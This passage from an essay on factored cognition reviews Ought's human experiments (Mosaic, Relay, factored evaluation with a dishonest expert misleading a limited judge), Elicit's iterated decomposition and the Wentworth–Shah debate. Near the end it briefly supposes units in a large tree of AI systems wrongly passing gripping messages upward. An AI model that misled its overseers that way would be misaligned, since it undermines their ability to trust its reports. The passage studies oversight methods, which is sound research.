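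The Kimi Team also limits the time a task can take, counting only the slowest subagent in each group. If three subagents take 10, 12 and 40 steps, and the coordinator takes one, the total is 41. Adding subagents lowers the total only if they shorten the 40-step job. If the coordinator can split that job into two halves of 20 steps, the total falls to 21.

On broad searches for information, the system scored 79.0 percent and a single agent scored 72.8 percent on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong items. The system was also up to 4.5 times as fast. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of learning to split tasks from the benefit of having many agents. But accuracy rose steadily during training, along with the amount of parallel work, so the coordinator was learning something useful.

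This is good evidence against a general version of Vaniver's doubt. A system can learn to split problems better, at a cost a company is willing to pay, when the results can be checked. This evidence doesn't extend to the questions amplification was meant for, where nobody can check the answer directly. The Kimi Team also chose training tasks that favor parallel work, such as searching many independent sources.

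Credit assignment within teams of language models is still at an early stage. Chenchen Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviewed 84 papers, systems and benchmarks available by May 2026. Only one explicitly estimated how much an individual message contributed, by comparing the result with what it would have been without that message. In a tree of questions, this is close to estimating whether a particular subquestion was worth asking. Zhang found no method that explicitly trains a team to decide when to stop.

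## What did Ought's experiments find?

Ought ran its first two sets of experiments in late 2018, months before Vaniver's essay, and began a third in March 2019. In all three, people did the work, and no model learned to improve how they divided it. The experiments mainly test the first complaint, that large problems may be impossible to convey in short messages.

### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

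Mosaic was Ought's web app for splitting questions into trees. In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. In six sessions, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. They saw one workspace at a time and usually had 90 seconds to work on it. Software assigned the work because a human manager had found assigning it harder than Ought expected.

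Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours in a tree, so the groups finished only a few of those they tried. These figures appear to be elapsed time, and the total labor per question may have been higher. One session covered five questions. If eight people spent two hours on five questions, that would be 16 hours of work, or more than three hours per question.

This supports the milder half of Vaniver's complaint. An SAT passage has little state, since one person can read it in a few minutes, yet passing that state around was still very inefficient. The sessions could not show whether some problems have too much state to write out at all. The rules caused some of the inefficiency. Ought found that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and came to prefer a limit on how much text each workspace could take in and send out, such as 400 characters.

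Participants proposed strategies for splitting questions in a group chat and a shared document, outside the tree, so the sessions hardly tested whether a tree can improve its own methods. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard." Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

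Ought was also building a prototype that stored and reused people's answers. Derek Elkins, its developer, tried it on the lambda calculus, a minimal language that can express any computation. After he answered questions to work through two short expressions, the prototype could evaluate every later expression without him. A tree can evidently run a procedure that somebody already knows how to split, but the SAT participants had to invent their splits as they went.

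### Ten-minute turns on programming problems

In Relay, the other early experiment, people worked in sequence rather than in a tree. From September to November 2018, programmers took ten-minute turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and working code. Each programmer received the problem, a shared document of notes and the code so far, then passed everything on to someone new to the problem. The 103 programmers tried 40 problems and solved four.

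Solving four of the 40 problems was a better result than it sounds, because many relays stopped at about the point where a single person might have been finishing. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen of the problems got fewer than five turns.

The individual relays are more informative. On one problem, players quickly built on each other's work and found the answer. On another, the answer after 13 turns was wrong by only one hundred-millionth. The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. One faulty line of code was still there at the end, because each player had only ten minutes to understand the program and find the mistake.

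One player later recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. Vaniver expected players to lose time to reading in this way. The same player made the most progress when the notes gave a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which requires no knowledge of the rest of the problem. Such a step avoids the long reading, but someone first has to understand the problem well enough to define the step.

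Ought was right to draw no firm conclusion from its experiments. Most players took only a few turns, but they needed several to learn to help the next player instead of pushing the solution as far as they could. Some could not have solved the problems alone, so splitting the work may not have caused their failures. Ought also never rigorously compared the players' results with those of people working alone.

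Relay also fits Vaniver's essay awkwardly. Vaniver complained that factored cognition would not even allow external notes like Maxwell's, but Relay's players had such notes, could all edit them, and saw the whole problem. They still struggled, even though this setup is close to the shared memory that Vaniver thought most reasoning needs. Their difficulties are therefore better evidence about working in ten-minute turns than about dividing a problem into a tree of smaller ones.

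### Judging answers instead of producing them

In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting up the production of answers to splitting up their evaluation. One reason was that factored generation needed extremely large trees for any interesting task, and in saying so Ought came close to conceding Vaniver's point about inefficiency. Ought also saw no need to use many small steps to reproduce what an expert or a model could already do directly. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. Finally, evaluation gives a model in training a signal about which of its attempts are better, whereas factored generation gives it only examples to copy, which don't provide that signal when the model can't copy them exactly.

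In the new experiments, a judge had to decide between two answers to a question about a review, such as what the critic thought of a music album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One was honest, and the other tried to make a wrong answer look right. The judge could ask up to six questions, and both experts answered each one. A new judge then decided which reply to believe, and could also ask questions. Neither expert could misquote the review, so a quote could in principle settle every dispute.

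Ought did not manage to show that this worked reliably. The trees were again too large. If every judge asks six questions, three levels of questions require 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 further decisions. One real tree still had no answer after more than two months, during which 22 people worked on 195 assignments. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single path through the tree and concede the rest. Even skilled participants made careless mistakes, so Ought also planned to give the same task to several people and let them vote.

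Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played to win, but mostly they did not. Many of the strategies suited only the rules of the game or album reviews, and Ought concluded that a few people with a background in probability and logic would have to work on the problem full time. Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested that the judge should always ask the experts how to choose between the answers, and then apply that method. The question of which method to use is very close to the kind Vaniver doubted a system could answer well about itself.

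This is the closest Ought's human experiments came to testing the second complaint. The players could find out whether they had won, so they had the outside standard that Vaniver thought such systems would lack. They still didn't find good ways to split questions. But a few months of part-time play is weak evidence about what a training process could find over many thousands of attempts.

Ought also trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to copy how people split questions. The training didn't reward it for finding better splits. One set of questions resembled Vaniver's golf ball example. To estimate the number of cells in a tiny frog, for instance, the model should generate questions about the volumes of the frog and of a cell, then divide. Its steps matched the human ones 15 percent of the time. Another set had factual questions that need several searches. A system that split each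 question and looked up the parts on Google got about 30 percent right. Ought called this weak evidence that such training might be promising.

### Arguments about movie reviews

The clearest numbers come from a study Ought published in January 2020, after Vaniver's essay. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. True or false, the expert then argued for the claim using subclaims and short quotes. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. Each judge saw one step, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely it was to be valid.

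Ought collected 2,722 such estimates on 49 arguments. To combine them, it ranked the estimates for each step, picked the one at a set percentile, and accepted the step if that estimate was above a set threshold. It accepted an argument only if it accepted every step. Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, so that the judges accepted as many true claims as possible while at least 80 percent of the claims they accepted were true.

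| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotes (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges evidently learned something from the arguments, since rejecting every claim would have been only 51 percent accurate. But the 69 percent accuracy depends on using almost the lowest estimate for each step, so a single skeptical judge could get an argument rejected. With the middle estimate and a threshold of 75 percent, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 55 percent.

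There is also no good evidence that the second level helped. Judges gave 34 correct verdicts on the 51 arguments in the first two rows and 33 on the 49 in the last row, though the comparison is rough because the totals differ. Judges who compared a claim with its subclaims could also see up to 600 characters of evidence, while judges at depth 1 could see only 400. Christiano's plan needs gains from many levels, and Ought itself listed a clear advantage for depth 2 among the things it had yet to show.

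The judges' mistakes bear more directly on Vaniver's intuition about big contexts. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats." Ebert meant immature adults in their twenties, and the review made this clear in several places, for example by mentioning that one of them had graduated from college. No quote of 200 characters could gather up these hints. Ought put the pattern in terms of probability. If *S* is the claim, *q* the quote and *t* the full text, then

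P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

This happened even though the full review was only about two pages long, perhaps 5,000 characters. It happened partly because of the rules, which allowed the second expert only to quote the review, not to say that these people were adults and point to the evidence. Ought proposed allowing such explanations, each with its own supporting quotes, but had not tried it. That would probably have fixed this case, because the expert had read the whole review and knew what the judge was missing.

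Other mistakes are harder to fix by changing the format. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that he was glad it had spread. But he was pleased about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. Judges overlooked this difference, much as someone checking the golf-ball estimate might overlook the packing. In another review, a whole paragraph conveyed approval of a film although no single sentence did, so the expert had little to quote.

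All these arguments were also easy in one respect, because Ought's staff wrote the claims and had been told to choose ones that a two-level argument could support well.

### From experiments to a research assistant

Ought had hoped to move on to arguments five levels deep and claims about whole collections of books. Instead, it ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, a software tool that first helped people make forecasts and later helped them find and read scientific papers. Ought continued to use factored cognition in Elicit. For example, to find out whether a study was double-blind, Elicit might ask a language model, for each paragraph, whether it mentions a placebo.

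Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, described how Ought improved such splits. Developers started with a simple one, ran it on papers for which they had the correct answers, and used a visual record of every call to the model to see which step had failed. They repaired that step and tried again. Accuracy on new papers rose on all three tasks:

- from 25 to 65 percent when describing the placebo in a medical trial
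- from 53 to 70 percent when reporting how well patients had kept to their treatment
- from 38 to 69 percent when answering questions about research on language processing

The original system answered from the one paragraph that looked most relevant, and in the placebo task it often picked the wrong one. Giving the model as much of the paper as possible instead raised accuracy only from 25 to 30 percent, so the 65 percent is evidence that small pieces can work better than one large context. But on the other two tasks, roughly half the improvement came from adding worked examples to the model's instructions, not from splitting.

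The work on placebos also shows that a good split is hard to recognize by looking at it. To decide whether a trial had used a placebo, the developers copied their own way of reasoning, which was to list the groups of patients, describe each one, and check whether any received a placebo. They also tried asking about each paragraph and combining the answers. Accuracy rose from 71 to 98 percent, almost entirely because of the paragraph method rather than the split that copied expert reasoning. A plain keyword search got 94 percent.

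This bears on Vaniver's second complaint more than any of Ought's experiments with people do. The splits improved, but people found and fixed the faults, and they always had the correct answers to check against. Reppert and colleagues hoped that models would eventually take over this work. They also warned that without better tools, "outcome-based training will eventually crush process supervision performance-wise." The same worry about competitiveness made Ought's question important to Christiano.

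In September 2023, Ought (2023) turned Elicit into a separate company, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of the staff. Christiano was one of three board members who approved the sale. Elicit now has more than 5 million researchers as users and searches over 138 million papers. By late August 2026, it had launched an agent that gathers evidence from papers, public data and a customer's own files and writes reports with citations. On August 31, Mohanty and Annamalai (2026) announced shared projects, in which researchers and AI agents work together, in *AI-powered research is now multiplayer*. A shared workspace is closer to what Vaniver wanted for designing a car than to Mosaic's isolated workspaces.

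### Wentworth and Shah on what Relay meant

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, declared the approach a failure in 2022, in a post he described as deliberately one-sided. A Relay participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that people kept repeating work until one player, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought anyone who had worked at a real company could have predicted this. In the summer of 2019, after Relay had ended, Christiano told him about an upcoming Ought experiment. Wentworth asked what the fallback was when Ought's experiments failed, and Christiano said it was more foundational research.

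Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that he had predicted the result without giving up on the approach. Before anyone had played, he wrote that one hard problem would take more than 50 times as long by relay, or about 1,500 turns, and that players would probably never solve it unless one of them could do so outright in ten minutes. For a 45-minute problem, he thought the fifth player might well ignore the first four and find the answer alone. Both men's views would lead one to expect Relay's result, so it is no reason to prefer either view. Another commenter made the related point that Ought had chosen problems where success would support a case for safety, rather than problems where failure would rule the method out.

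Shah and Wentworth mainly disagreed about how much human organizations resemble a tree of AI systems. Shah expected the AI units to care only about the task, unlike people, who bring other desires to work. Wentworth answered that good intentions are not enough in a very large tree. If a unit far down wrongly reports that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something, other units may keep passing the message upward because it is gripping. The group would then fail in a way that no higher unit had started, unlike in the search Vaniver imagined.

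Shah also pointed out that 100 rounds of Christiano's scheme, with two subquestions per unit, would approximate an organization of 2<sup>100</sup> workers, which could use strategies that no human organization could. Wentworth saw no reason to expect that, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

Wentworth did accept one of Shah's arguments, that copies of a single model need to be taught an elaborate way of cooperating only once. Relay's players were mostly strangers with a few turns' practice. But he replied that if the plan depends on this advantage, the proposals should give it a more central place, and testing it on people should be a high priority.
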